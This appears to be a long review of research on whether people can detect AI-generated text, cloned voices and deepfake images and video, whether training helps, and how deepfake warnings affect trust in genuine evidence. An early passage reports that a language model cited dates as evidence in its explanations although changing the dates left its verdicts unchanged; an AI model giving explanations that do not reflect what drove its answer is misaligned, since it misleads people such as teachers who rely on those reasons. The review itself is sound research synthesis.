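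However, a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict. Nearly one in ten of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations of human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, the model's verdict changed on no more than four, about as many as changed when they reran the same instruction. A teacher who showed a student such an explanation might be giving a reason that had not affected the verdict. People's explanations can be unreliable too, as they were for the listeners in Mai and colleagues' study.

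Nobody appears to have tested readers like the five in Russell and colleagues' study on text from the models of 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that such text still has patterns a reader could learn to recognize. Opus 5.5 named the company behind 98% of the texts written by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. Its explanations linked Gemini, for example, with clichés and invented quotations, which experienced readers also looked for in 2024. But a pattern that a language model picks up may be too faint for a person to notice.

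Machine-written text is harder to detect when it imitates a particular author. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT existed, and on machine-written passages of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of the machine passages after seeing five passages by an author and being told to copy the style. They wrote the other set from only a short request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

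| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine, short request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of scientific writing only, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The programs missed at most 5% of the imitations of fiction. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge, possibly because its authors have less room for a personal style. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" (part human, part machine) as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

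Epoch AI did not test people on these imitations, so it is unknown whether experienced readers would do better than the programs. Experienced readers relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure, which a model changes when it copies an author's style. But some of them also noticed when an article lacked original ideas or a clear purpose, and copying a style does not supply these. Testing readers and programs on the same imitations would show whether people still add anything to the best software, though they probably add little for ordinary machine text.

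### Professionals who judge writing

Most people who judge writing for a living but have handled little machine text detect it poorly. The German university lecturers in Ramos's review recognised 57% of machine-written excerpts and 64% of human ones, about as well as the general readers in TURING. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the lecturers and the automated detectors in that study both had particular trouble with machine text of a professional standard. It also cites a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction judged abstracts with accuracy not significantly better than chance.

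Other professions did no better. In Ramos's review, 17 people who read applications for a medical school correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a personal statement 56% of the time. Eight experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery struggled to tell machine-written abstracts from published ones, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish a machine's advice from an expert's. Most of these groups were small, but they covered several professions and kinds of text, and none of the results suggests that expert knowledge of a subject helps much.

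Professional training may even mislead readers, because it teaches them to recognise good work, and language models write fluent, well-organised prose. Ramos reports that readers of surgical manuscripts and of applications to medical school and spine surgery fellowships often thought the machine-written texts were better and mistook them for human work. Readers who treat quality as a sign of a human author will make more mistakes as models improve.

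The two raters who scored 97% and 99% on personal statements for a physical therapy course are an exception. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either these two had unusual skill or the machine's statements were unusually easy to recognise. Statements that a model writes from similar instructions may resemble one another so closely that anyone who reads all of them will notice. The medical school readers judged the same kind of document and were barely better than chance, so the genre does not explain the difference. Swapping the two sets of statements between the groups would show whether the readers or the texts made the difference.

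Self-reported expertise is also hard to interpret. Loth and colleagues found that visitors who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of news texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. But since machines wrote nearly all the texts in that study, the correlation may show only that these visitors were more likely to answer "machine".

### Trained listeners

Researchers have hardly tested whether trained listeners are better at recognising synthetic speech. We might expect them to be, because musicians are better than most people at hearing small differences in pitch, timbre and tempo, and forensic voice experts are better at picking a known voice out of a line-up. Lavan and colleagues suggest that musicians, phoneticians (who study speech sounds), or people who often hear AI voices may be more sensitive to synthetic speech, but they did not test this.

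Linguistic training had no significant effect on detection in the experiment by San Segundo and colleagues. Eleven of the 28 Spanish listeners had studied linguistics, and none of the 26 Japanese listeners had. However, individual scores varied by about seven points either side of the average, so a comparison of 11 people with 17 could easily miss an advantage of five or six points. The researchers also asked only about academic background, so someone who had studied grammar would count as trained, although only phonetics teaches people to listen closely to sounds. The few listeners who mentioned particular consonants were nearly always right, which suggests that testing phoneticians would be worthwhile.

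Specialists have more often helped prepare listening tests than taken them. For *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024), two sociolinguists, who study how speech varies between groups, listened to 344 real and fake clips and chose five features that help tell them apart. The study tested students, so it does not show how well the sociolinguists themselves could detect fakes. Likewise, the deepfake specialists in Malinka and colleagues' experiment only rated the quality of the fake.

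In *Perceptual Evaluation of Synthetic Voice Detection with Dysphonic Speakers*, Romero, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) played genuine and cloned voices to 26 Spanish listeners with no clinical training. Half the voices were dysphonic, meaning rough, breathy or unsteady because of a voice disorder, and three speech professionals had graded the severity of each speaker's dysphonia. The listeners were close to chance on English voices. In Spanish, they recognised 62% of genuine healthy voices and 75% of genuine voices with mild or moderate dysphonia, but they also mistook more clones of the dysphonic voices for real ones. Slight roughness made them more likely to answer "human" but no better at telling real voices from clones.

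Speech therapists hear damaged voices every day, so they might be harder to mislead. They might also be less likely to doubt a genuine speaker with severe dysphonia, whose voice sounds strange to most people. Romero and colleagues suggest testing whether musical training or a background in linguistics improves detection, and speech therapists would be just as interesting to test.

Forensic voice examiners usually compare a recording of an unknown speaker with recordings of a suspect and judge how strongly the evidence suggests that they are the same person. A good clone can defeat that comparison because it is meant to sound like the suspect. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes write that forensic laboratories have no robust way of detecting deepfakes. They are developing a method using recordings of 16 speakers of four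 varieties of English, along with clones of their voices. Examiners would have a genuine recording of the speaker to compare with the suspected fake, so the results will not show how well they could judge a single clip on its own.

*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) found that clones also made a speaker recognition program used by two Argentine forensic laboratories much less accurate. The researchers then trained a simple detector on one collection of clones, where 98% of its alarms were correct. On clips from other sources, only 50% were correct, no better than guessing. A commercial detector did better and accepted all four genuine recordings, but it could miss a clone when there was background chatter. The tests of the speaker recognition program used clones of only one man's voice, and no human examiner took part.

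*Same Speaker, Not Human* tested only two forensic examiners. A useful experiment would have several dozen examiners, sound engineers, musicians and untrained people judge the same clips, half of them genuine, and would record how much synthetic speech each person hears at work. Without that record, an advantage for sound engineers could come from their trained hearing or from time spent with voice generators. Similarly, people who rated themselves experts in computing had a four-point advantage in Müller and Choong's game, but they may have heard more synthetic voices than other players.

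## Whether training improves detection

The best readers Russell and colleagues tested had edited machine-written prose for work. Most people would spend far less time learning to spot fakes. Researchers have tried to teach some of that skill in minutes, with four kinds of help.

People who study labelled examples may learn to notice differences they can't put into words, so nobody has to identify those differences beforehand. Teaching people cues, such as pauses in odd places, helps only if the cues really are more common in synthetic material. Feedback after every answer makes people commit to a judgment before they learn the truth, so it can expose a mistaken theory as well as suggest a better one. Showing people a detector's result improves their accuracy only if the detector is good and they follow the result, and they may be no more skilled once the detector is gone.

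### Feedback on pairs of Czech texts

Milička and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether feedback helps people detect machine-written text. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each passage from a varied collection of Czech writing and asked it to continue in the same style. Each test pair consisted of about 100 words of the continuation and about 100 words from a later part of the original. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, judged 17 pairs each. For each pair, they chose which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group saw the right answer after each pair, while participants in the other group learned only their total scores at the end.

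When judging pairs of texts, participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Exactly one text in each pair was machine-generated, so participants couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious. The gain therefore reflects a better ability to tell the texts apart. These scores correspond to only about 61% and 54% on single texts.

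The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before participants had learned much. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next with feedback, but did not rise without it. A steady 5% rise would have taken accuracy from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. Actual accuracy fluctuated, and the group with feedback was consistently ahead only in the second half of the test.

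Even 74% accuracy on pairs would correspond to only about 68% on single texts. If a machine wrote ten of 100 essays, a teacher with that skill would flag about seven of them, along with about 29 human-written essays.

Feedback had a clearer effect on misplaced certainty. Both groups were about equally confident, with average ratings of 4.2 and 4.3. Yet when participants without feedback gave the top rating of 7, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. In that group, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 13% lower odds of a right answer. Participants with feedback were mostly right when they felt certain, but once the researchers adjusted for other factors, confidence did not significantly predict accuracy in that group either. Feedback removed the harmful overconfidence, but the evidence that it made confidence a useful guide is weaker.

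### What the feedback corrected

Participants in both groups found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. The odds of a right answer were higher when the human text seemed easier, nearly eight times as high without feedback and 3.4 times as high with it. Participants who got feedback therefore relied less on this mistaken rule but still used it.

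Feedback also weakened expectations about style. Participants without it expected machine text to be formal, static, full of nouns and carefully prepared, like an administrative document. They did well when the machine's text matched this expectation and badly when it was livelier than the human text. Such differences in style had almost no effect on the accuracy of participants who received feedback.

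The only people who were wrong on nearly every pair were a few who received no feedback. Someone who is consistently wrong can tell the texts apart but has the labels reversed. A few corrections are enough to make such a person a good detector, which may explain part of the gap between the groups.

Participants may have learned to recognize the patterns of one model at one setting. The researchers set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable next token, which makes prose more repetitive than a chatbot's usual output. In the paper's sample pair, GPT-4o's text has a mushroom expert begin four sentences in a row with "I love". Most participants were students or recent graduates, and the average age was 24. The researchers did not test participants later without feedback.

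According to Milička and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues compared three short lessons given before the test instead of during it. Some readers learned which cues help and which mislead, some saw examples with explanations, and some compared a labelled human text with a labelled machine text. All three raised scores, but only the one with examples did so significantly, and accuracy reached only about 55%. The machine texts came from GPT-3, so the figure is now of historical interest.

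A later experiment, *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, supports this. Both feedback and teaching material improved detection, but adding the material to feedback brought no significant further gain. People may not need an explanation of the cues if they can check their guesses often enough.

### Training listeners

Examples and practice have helped listeners only a little. In an experiment by Mai and colleagues, hearing five labelled fakes raised accuracy by 3.8 points. In a game run by Müller and Choong, players saw the correct answer and a detector's verdict after each guess. Their average accuracy rose by about four points, partly because weaker players dropped out.

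Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested longer training with labelled examples. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, a third spoken by real people and two thirds in cloned voices. They then listened for about 12 minutes to stories in the same voices, labelled "human" or "AI", and judged 297 new sentences.

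After training, listeners' d′ for telling human from cloned speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54. For an unbiased listener, that corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 58% to 61%. Yang and colleagues conclude that discrimination did not improve, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so a small gain remains plausible. Listeners did better, and improved more, on clones made from only a short sample (d′ rose from 0.51 to 0.76) than on clones from a model trained further on the speaker's voice (0.27 to 0.34).

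Response bias changed much more than d′. Listeners became much more willing to answer "AI", perhaps because they had learned from the labels that most of the voices were synthetic. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for clones and real voices, but a shift like this raises accuracy on clones and lowers it on real voices.

The team also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. They found that responses to real and cloned voices differed at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds after a change in the sound in the second session, but found no such differences in the first. Yang and colleagues conclude that hearing adapts before people can use the difference in their judgments. However, they analyzed each session separately and had no untrained comparison group. The change may have come from listening to hundreds of sentences rather than the training, or the two sessions may have differed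 by chance.

*Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* included a comparison group. In 2023, the researchers gave students in six university classes a 15-to-20-minute lesson on listening for five cues, such as pitch, pauses and audible breath. Students in three other classes read a short article about deepfakes. Everyone judged the same 20 clips about a month before and a month after the lesson or reading, and could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong.

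| | Lesson on cues (99 students) | Article only (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Change on synthetic clips | 0 points | +3 points |
| Change on genuine clips | +3 points | +10 points |
| Change on all clips | +1 point | +4 points |

The students who only read the article improved more. This result is fragile. There were only four genuine clips, so a ten-point gain means the average student got less than half a clip more right. Entire classes also received the same treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the lesson had no visible benefit a month later, apart from making students a little less likely to answer "unsure".

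General training against scams may not help people detect synthetic voices either. In the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, listeners who had already received phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for all listeners.

### Learning to say "fake"

If people catch more fakes after training but the test contains no genuine items, they may just have become more suspicious. A test with only a few genuine items can also mislead. The classroom test had 16 fakes among its 20 clips, so a student who heard no difference between the clips but called 85% of them fake would have scored about 71%.

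Some of the trained students may have become more inclined to answer "fake". The researchers looked at 353 clips that students had marked "unsure" before the lesson. Afterwards, the students correctly identified 85% of the fakes among these clips, but recognised only about 20% of the genuine ones as real. They had resolved their doubts by answering "fake" almost regardless of the clip. Across all the clips, however, their accuracy on genuine recordings did not fall, so the effect may be limited to clips that people are already unsure about.

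The evidence on images is clearer, because Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested the same people on single images and on pairs. They randomly assigned 524 participants to one of five image generators and to one of two kinds of training. Both kinds used a short video and practice questions. General training covered the typical faults of all five generators, and specific training covered only those of the generator the participant would be tested on. The table shows accuracy on single faces, half of them real, before and after training.

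| Generator | General training | Specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

General training made people worse at judging single faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the same people chose the real face from a pair, they scored 93% both before and after training. They could still tell the faces apart, so they must have become more likely to see faults in any face, which lowers accuracy on single images but not on pairs. General training lowered accuracy on real photographs in the tests for three of the five generators, while specific training did not lower it significantly for any.

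However, specific training is hard to use outside a laboratory, because someone who receives a suspicious photograph doesn't know which program made it, or whether any program did. General training is the realistic option, but it was the kind that made people doubt real photographs.

The Swansea University researchers found a similar side effect with deepfake video. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, summarises an experiment that gave participants feedback on their performance to try to reduce overconfidence. The feedback did not improve accuracy or the match between confidence and accuracy, though confidence fell slightly in one of the feedback conditions. After feedback, participants were also more inclined than the control group to suspect that later videos were deepfakes.

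This is the opposite of the Czech readers' result, but the experiments differed in more than their material. It is unclear from the Swansea summary whether participants learned the right answer for each video or only their overall score. People who see only a poor overall score learn that they are easily fooled but not what they missed, so doubting more videos is a natural response. The summary also omits the number of participants and the size of the effects, so it is weak evidence of how common this reaction is.

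Feedback does not always cause this reaction. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, asked 110 people to judge 40 videos, half of them fake, and told them the truth after each answer. Participants then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order, and later did the same with a second set. The share of fakes they caught rose from 51% to 61% in the first set and from 47% to 61% in the second. The share of genuine videos they wrongly called fake barely changed, staying at about a quarter.

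On these figures, d′ rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 in the first set and from 0.51 to 0.96 in the second. But participants had already seen the answers for these videos, so the gain may come only from memory. Even so, they were wrong about nearly a third of the videos on the second viewing, and they misjudged about a fifth of those they had judged correctly the first time. Someone who has seen a correction of a fake video may therefore still misjudge it on seeing it again.

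### What the pooled results show

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 49% to 62%), which was not significantly better than guessing. In experiments that gave people help, such as training with feedback, advice from an AI, or videos in which software had exaggerated the faults, average accuracy was 65.1% (55% to 74%).

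The gap of almost ten points comes mostly from comparing different experiments, with different fakes and participants, so it does not measure the effect of training. The two intervals also overlap. The average for people with help includes those who saw a machine's advice as they answered, which may have improved their answers without teaching them anything. The Czech readers with feedback also happened to score 65.1%, but they judged pairs, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

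Of the 67 accuracy results behind the overall average, 44 concern images or video, 15 text and only eight audio. The interval for audio alone runs from 38% to 83%, which is too wide to be very informative. The researchers also finished their search in October 2024, and many of the fakes were already old by then, so we can learn little from the average about how well people would recognise a current voice clone, with or without training.

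Other reviews agree that help has some effect but differ on how reliable it is. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments designed to improve detection, considerably higher than in other experiments, but urge caution about the practical value of this improvement. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, call the results of such interventions mixed. Two of the three had earlier run one of the less successful experiments, which tested 454 participants on deepfake videos. *Study shows humans do not easily detect deepfakes* (2023) reports that people did fairly poorly even with hints on what to look for.

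### A detector's verdict

People often ignore a detector's verdict, even though seeing it should help them more than any lesson if the detector is much better than they are. In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, participants who could see a model's verdict adjusted their answers only 24% of the time and changed their minds only 12% of the time. In another experiment, by Boyd and colleagues, people working with a model that was 90% accurate were right only 63% of the time.

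One reason may be that a bare verdict gives people nothing they can see for themselves. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, 2023) compared a written warning that a video was fake with a version in which software had amplified the video's faults. The warning improved detection, but the amplified faults were more convincing. Amplification falls between a verdict and a lesson, because viewers see where the face is distorted but still depend on software to find the distortion. If the software amplifies harmless features of a genuine video, it could also make viewers wrongly confident that the video is fake.

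Following a detector makes sense only where it is accurate. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On videos of everyday activities filmed with phones, the detectors' accuracy fell to 53.7%, while people reached 78.4%. Viewers who followed a detector on these videos would usually have done worse than by judging for themselves. Following a detector is much more useful for ordinary machine-written text, on which the best programs now make very few mistakes.

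### Whether gains last and carry over

Guo and colleagues invited their participants back after five months, and 342 of the 524 returned. They repeated the test they had taken straight after training, with the same images and no reminder of the lesson. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the 20 comparisons, and the largest drop was 7.3 points. Participants did similarly well on new images from the same generator.

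*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, a 2025 experiment, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to an untrained control group or to one of five kinds of training: written tips, tips with example images, a game of finding the fault in an image, ten images with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. The most successful training raised accuracy by up to 13 points without making people worse at recognising real photographs. Two weeks later, on different images, the trained groups were no longer significantly better than the control group.

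The results may differ because Guo and colleagues trained everyone in their experiment, so we can't tell how well untrained people would have done after five months. The participants who returned may also have been the more interested ones. In the larger experiment, the advantage over untrained people had shrunk, but the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so a small advantage may have survived. Guo and colleagues' training also lasted longer and included practice questions that explained each answer, which could have made it more memorable.

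Carrying the skill over to a new system is harder, because different systems make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues catalogued the faults in 500 generated faces before writing their lessons. More than half of the StyleGAN faces with earrings had mismatched ones, but none of the GPT-5 faces did. An overly perfect, idealised look was common in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 but absent from those made by the three older designs. Someone trained to check earrings would therefore get no help from doing so with a GPT-5 portrait, and might take its matching earrings as a sign that it was real.

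Newer systems sometimes produce faces that are easier to detect. Before training, participants recognised faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 as synthetic more often than those from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020. The newer faces' idealised look is easy to notice without training, whereas StyleGAN's faults are small and local. Training would need to keep up as synthetic faces become easier or harder to detect, and its designers can't know in advance which faults the next system will remove.

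Researchers at the Australian National University trained people to spot AI-generated faces by paying attention to six general qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and memorability, instead of using lists of faults. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that all participants improved and the best were nearly perfect. But the faces came from StyleGAN, and the team does not yet know whether the skill works on other generators or how long it lasts.

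The evidence for voices is even thinner. Yang and colleagues tested listeners on new sentences after training, but with the same three speakers and synthesiser. The students in the classroom trial heard the same clips twice. Neither experiment trained listeners on one speech system and tested them on another, although someone who takes a course this year and gets a fraudulent call next year will probably hear a different system.

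The experienced readers studied by Russell and colleagues successfully applied their skill to a new model. They had learned from far more material than participants in training experiments, who typically get fewer than twenty examples, often from a single system.

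## Whether knowing about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine evidence

Most people learn about deepfakes from the news, and come away knowing that convincing fakes exist but not how to recognise one. Police in Pennsylvania once accused a woman of making a deepfake video of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no sign that anyone had altered the video, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, mention the case as a sign that people other than political partisans also disbelieve genuine footage. They also mention supporters of Donald Trump who suspected that the video of him conceding the 2020 election was a deepfake.

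### What an experiment has to show

If awareness of deepfakes causes general distrust, people who learn about them should become less likely to believe genuine recordings without getting better at telling genuine from fake. Their response criterion (c) would move towards "fake" while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

Comparing people who know a lot about deepfakes with people who know little can't show whether this knowledge makes people doubt genuine evidence, because the two groups also differ in age, politics and news habits. Researchers have to randomly assign people to get a warning or see a deepfake, or not, and then have everyone judge the same mix of genuine and fake items. Without fake items, they can't tell whether a fall in belief came with better detection, and without genuine items, they can't tell whether a rise in suspicion reflects skill or general distrust. Few experiments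 have met all these requirements.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Asking "is this fake?" is a trigger of the kind Levine describes, so it makes the unwarned group suspicious too and shrinks the measured effect of the warning. But the question also reminds warned people to apply the warning to the clip, which they might not do at home.

Some extra doubt is reasonable. A person who cannot tell real recordings from fakes at all should doubt each one in proportion to the share that are fake, and a warning may correct an estimate of that share that was too low. Doubt becomes harmful when it rises above that level.

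### The first experiments

In a British experiment published in 2020, which Ternovski and colleagues cite, 2,005 people watched one of three versions of a well-known deepfake in which the comedian Jordan Peele made a synthetic Barack Obama insult Donald Trump. Two versions, 4 and 26 seconds long, stopped before the trick became clear. The full version, just over a minute long, showed Peele doing the voice. Between 15% and 17% of each group believed that Obama had ever insulted Trump that way. About 36% of those who saw a short version said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full one. People who didn't know also trusted news on social media slightly less.

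*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites this result for the claim that the very existence of deepfakes reduces trust in news, but the evidence is much weaker than that. Seeing a short version of the video made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people rated their trust 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale. The effect on trust through uncertainty was therefore 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 points. Even that may be due to other differences between sure and unsure people, because the researchers could assign people to a video but not to a state of uncertainty. Nobody judged a genuine recording, and the group that had just learned how the deepfake worked was the least uncertain. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of unexplained deepfakes, and provides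 very little about the effects of knowing that deepfakes exist.

Ternovski and colleagues directly tested the effect of knowing about deepfakes. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician propose making doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. They saw either a genuine video or a deepfake of the same speech. Half of the viewers saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

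Without the warning, viewers could not tell the genuine video from the fake. The warning raised agreement that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the fake video and 0.73 points for the genuine one (0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations). The difference was not statistically significant, but a helpful warning would have raised agreement more for the fake video.

The second experiment used only a genuine clip of a real politician. Another 1,925 people, all of whom knew Mitt Romney was a Republican, watched him promise in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. The warning raised agreement by 0.26 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows how viewers' answers changed for the fake clip in the first experiment and the genuine one in the second.

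| Viewers' answer | Fake clip, no warning | Fake clip, warning | Genuine Romney clip, no warning | Genuine Romney clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a deepfake | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| It is not a deepfake | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |

For both clips, about one viewer in ten switched to calling the video a deepfake. Warned viewers were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so the doubt extended beyond the video to his political record.

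The effect was probably larger than it would be in daily life because the warning appeared directly above the clip, and people may well take a warning placed there as a comment on the clip itself. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people usually hear about deepfakes from a news source, often long before they see a particular video. They did not test how quickly the effect fades. They also chose the Romney clip because it was surprising, so the result may apply mainly to genuine recordings in which someone seems out of character.

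A similar effect appeared with written news, even though participants were not asked about fakes. In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023), van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme had 1,305 Americans read one of several articles and then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read that misinformation was spreading everywhere found the headlines less credible than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. So did people who had read a piece of misinformation, unless a fact-check followed it. An article explaining that false information is fairly rare did not change the ratings.

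The measured effect of the warning was at least about four points on the scale, the smallest difference that would be statistically significant with roughly 260 people in each group. Because every headline was true, the study could not show whether warned readers would also have rejected more false ones.

### Replications and exceptions

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, came closer to the full design. They randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Another watched a similar video about making art with the same programs, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine and the researchers had made the other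 four with AI.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Video about art | about 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Video about disinformation | 0.14 | −0.22 |

(The paper gives a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but its own confidence interval runs only from 0.03 to 0.38, with a midpoint of about 0.20.)

People who saw the disinformation video leaned further towards "fake" but were no better at telling the items apart, as we would expect if the video caused general distrust. However, the differences in c between the groups were not significant (p = 0.117). The evidence for an effect comes from a second analysis, of individual answers, in which the disinformation video raised the odds of answering "fake" by 16%, or about four percentage points. That analysis treated all the answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which makes a small effect look more certain than it is. The individual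 values of c are also very noisy, because each person saw only four genuine items, and changing one answer about them moves the false alarm rate by 25 points. The video probably caused a small shift towards answering "fake", but the experiment was too small to measure it well.

Even a four-point rise in general skepticism would do more harm than good where false news is rare. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that it makes up less than 1% of the news people get. Out of 1,000 stories, a reader who became four percentage points more likely to reject any story, true or false, would doubt about 40 more true stories and, on average, catch less than one more false one.

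Two of the Canadian results don't fit the idea that knowing about deepfakes makes people more doubtful. The art video's effect was between zero and that of the disinformation video, and was not statistically distinguishable from either. People who said they already knew about generative AI were less likely to call news fake than people who didn't, though the experiment did not assign this knowledge.

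Warnings can also affect belief without changing whether people say a video is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. Contrary to what Ternovski and colleagues found, a general warning that deepfakes exist had no effect on whether viewers thought the video was fake, but viewers who had read it thought the speaker was less likely to be guilty. Experiments that measure only whether people think a video is fake may therefore miss some of the doubt that a warning creates. That doubt was an improvement here because the confessions were fake. The experiments did not include a genuine confession, so they could not test whether people would discount that too.

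The same limit applies to *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, in which participants judged a deepfake video of a supposed witness. A warning made them much more likely to call the video fake and somewhat less likely to find it reliable. The witness's presented credibility did not affect how fake the video seemed, but it affected how reliable people found the video about as much as the warning did. This supports the view that people judge a recording partly by its source.

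The warnings have some defenders. Tenhundfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which warnings doubled the number of people who identified a deepfake, although almost 80% still missed it.

### Distrust that sends people to other sources

People who trust the news less may keep reading it. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this on readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. According to the plan in Campante's *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), one randomly chosen group saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which one in each pair was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

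The guessing game raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, by 0.1. But their daily visits to its website and apps rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscribers who had played the game were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscription, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads, even if people trust it slightly less. They state that one of them works for the newspaper, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

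*How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* reports a similar shift. In two experiments, people who read news coverage of misinformation trusted news on social media less but trusted print news more. This may be because most such coverage blames social media for the problem. If awareness of deepfakes works the same way, it lowers trust in some sources and raises it in others. People who trust no newspaper to begin with have nowhere to shift their trust, and neither experiment provides much evidence about them.

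### Voices

Almost all of this evidence concerns video, images and headlines. In the experiment by Erscoi and Kinnunen, listeners who read a scenario about a malicious organisation marked 1.9 percentage points less of the synthetic speech as fake than the other listeners did, with a margin of error of about nine points. Since listeners marked only 19% of the synthetic speech on average, the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter. If the scenario made listeners more distrustful in general, they would mark more genuine speech as fake, but the published figures on its effect cover only synthetic speech.

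Lavan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing exposure. Good clones lowered belief in the same genuine recordings by 19 percentage points, far more than any warning has. Listeners' ability to tell real voices from clones (d′) collapsed, while their overall tendency to call recordings fake (c) barely changed. People can therefore lose faith in genuine recordings because the fakes have become good, without becoming more suspicious.

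In that experiment and the others that used only commercial clones, listeners still leaned towards "genuine". This counts against the idea that people now presume recordings to be fake, but it doesn't rule out a smaller shift, since listeners may have leaned further towards "genuine" five years ago. Müller and Choong measured a fall in accuracy on genuine speech between 2021 and 2026, which suggests such a shift, but they didn't experimentally vary how much players knew about deepfakes, and the clips had also changed.

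### What labels do to unlabelled items

A label, unlike a general warning, applies to one item, and people can also draw conclusions from its absence. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect, in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after the researchers explain how they chose which items to label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a related experiment on images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and to doubt true claims when the picture carried an AI label.

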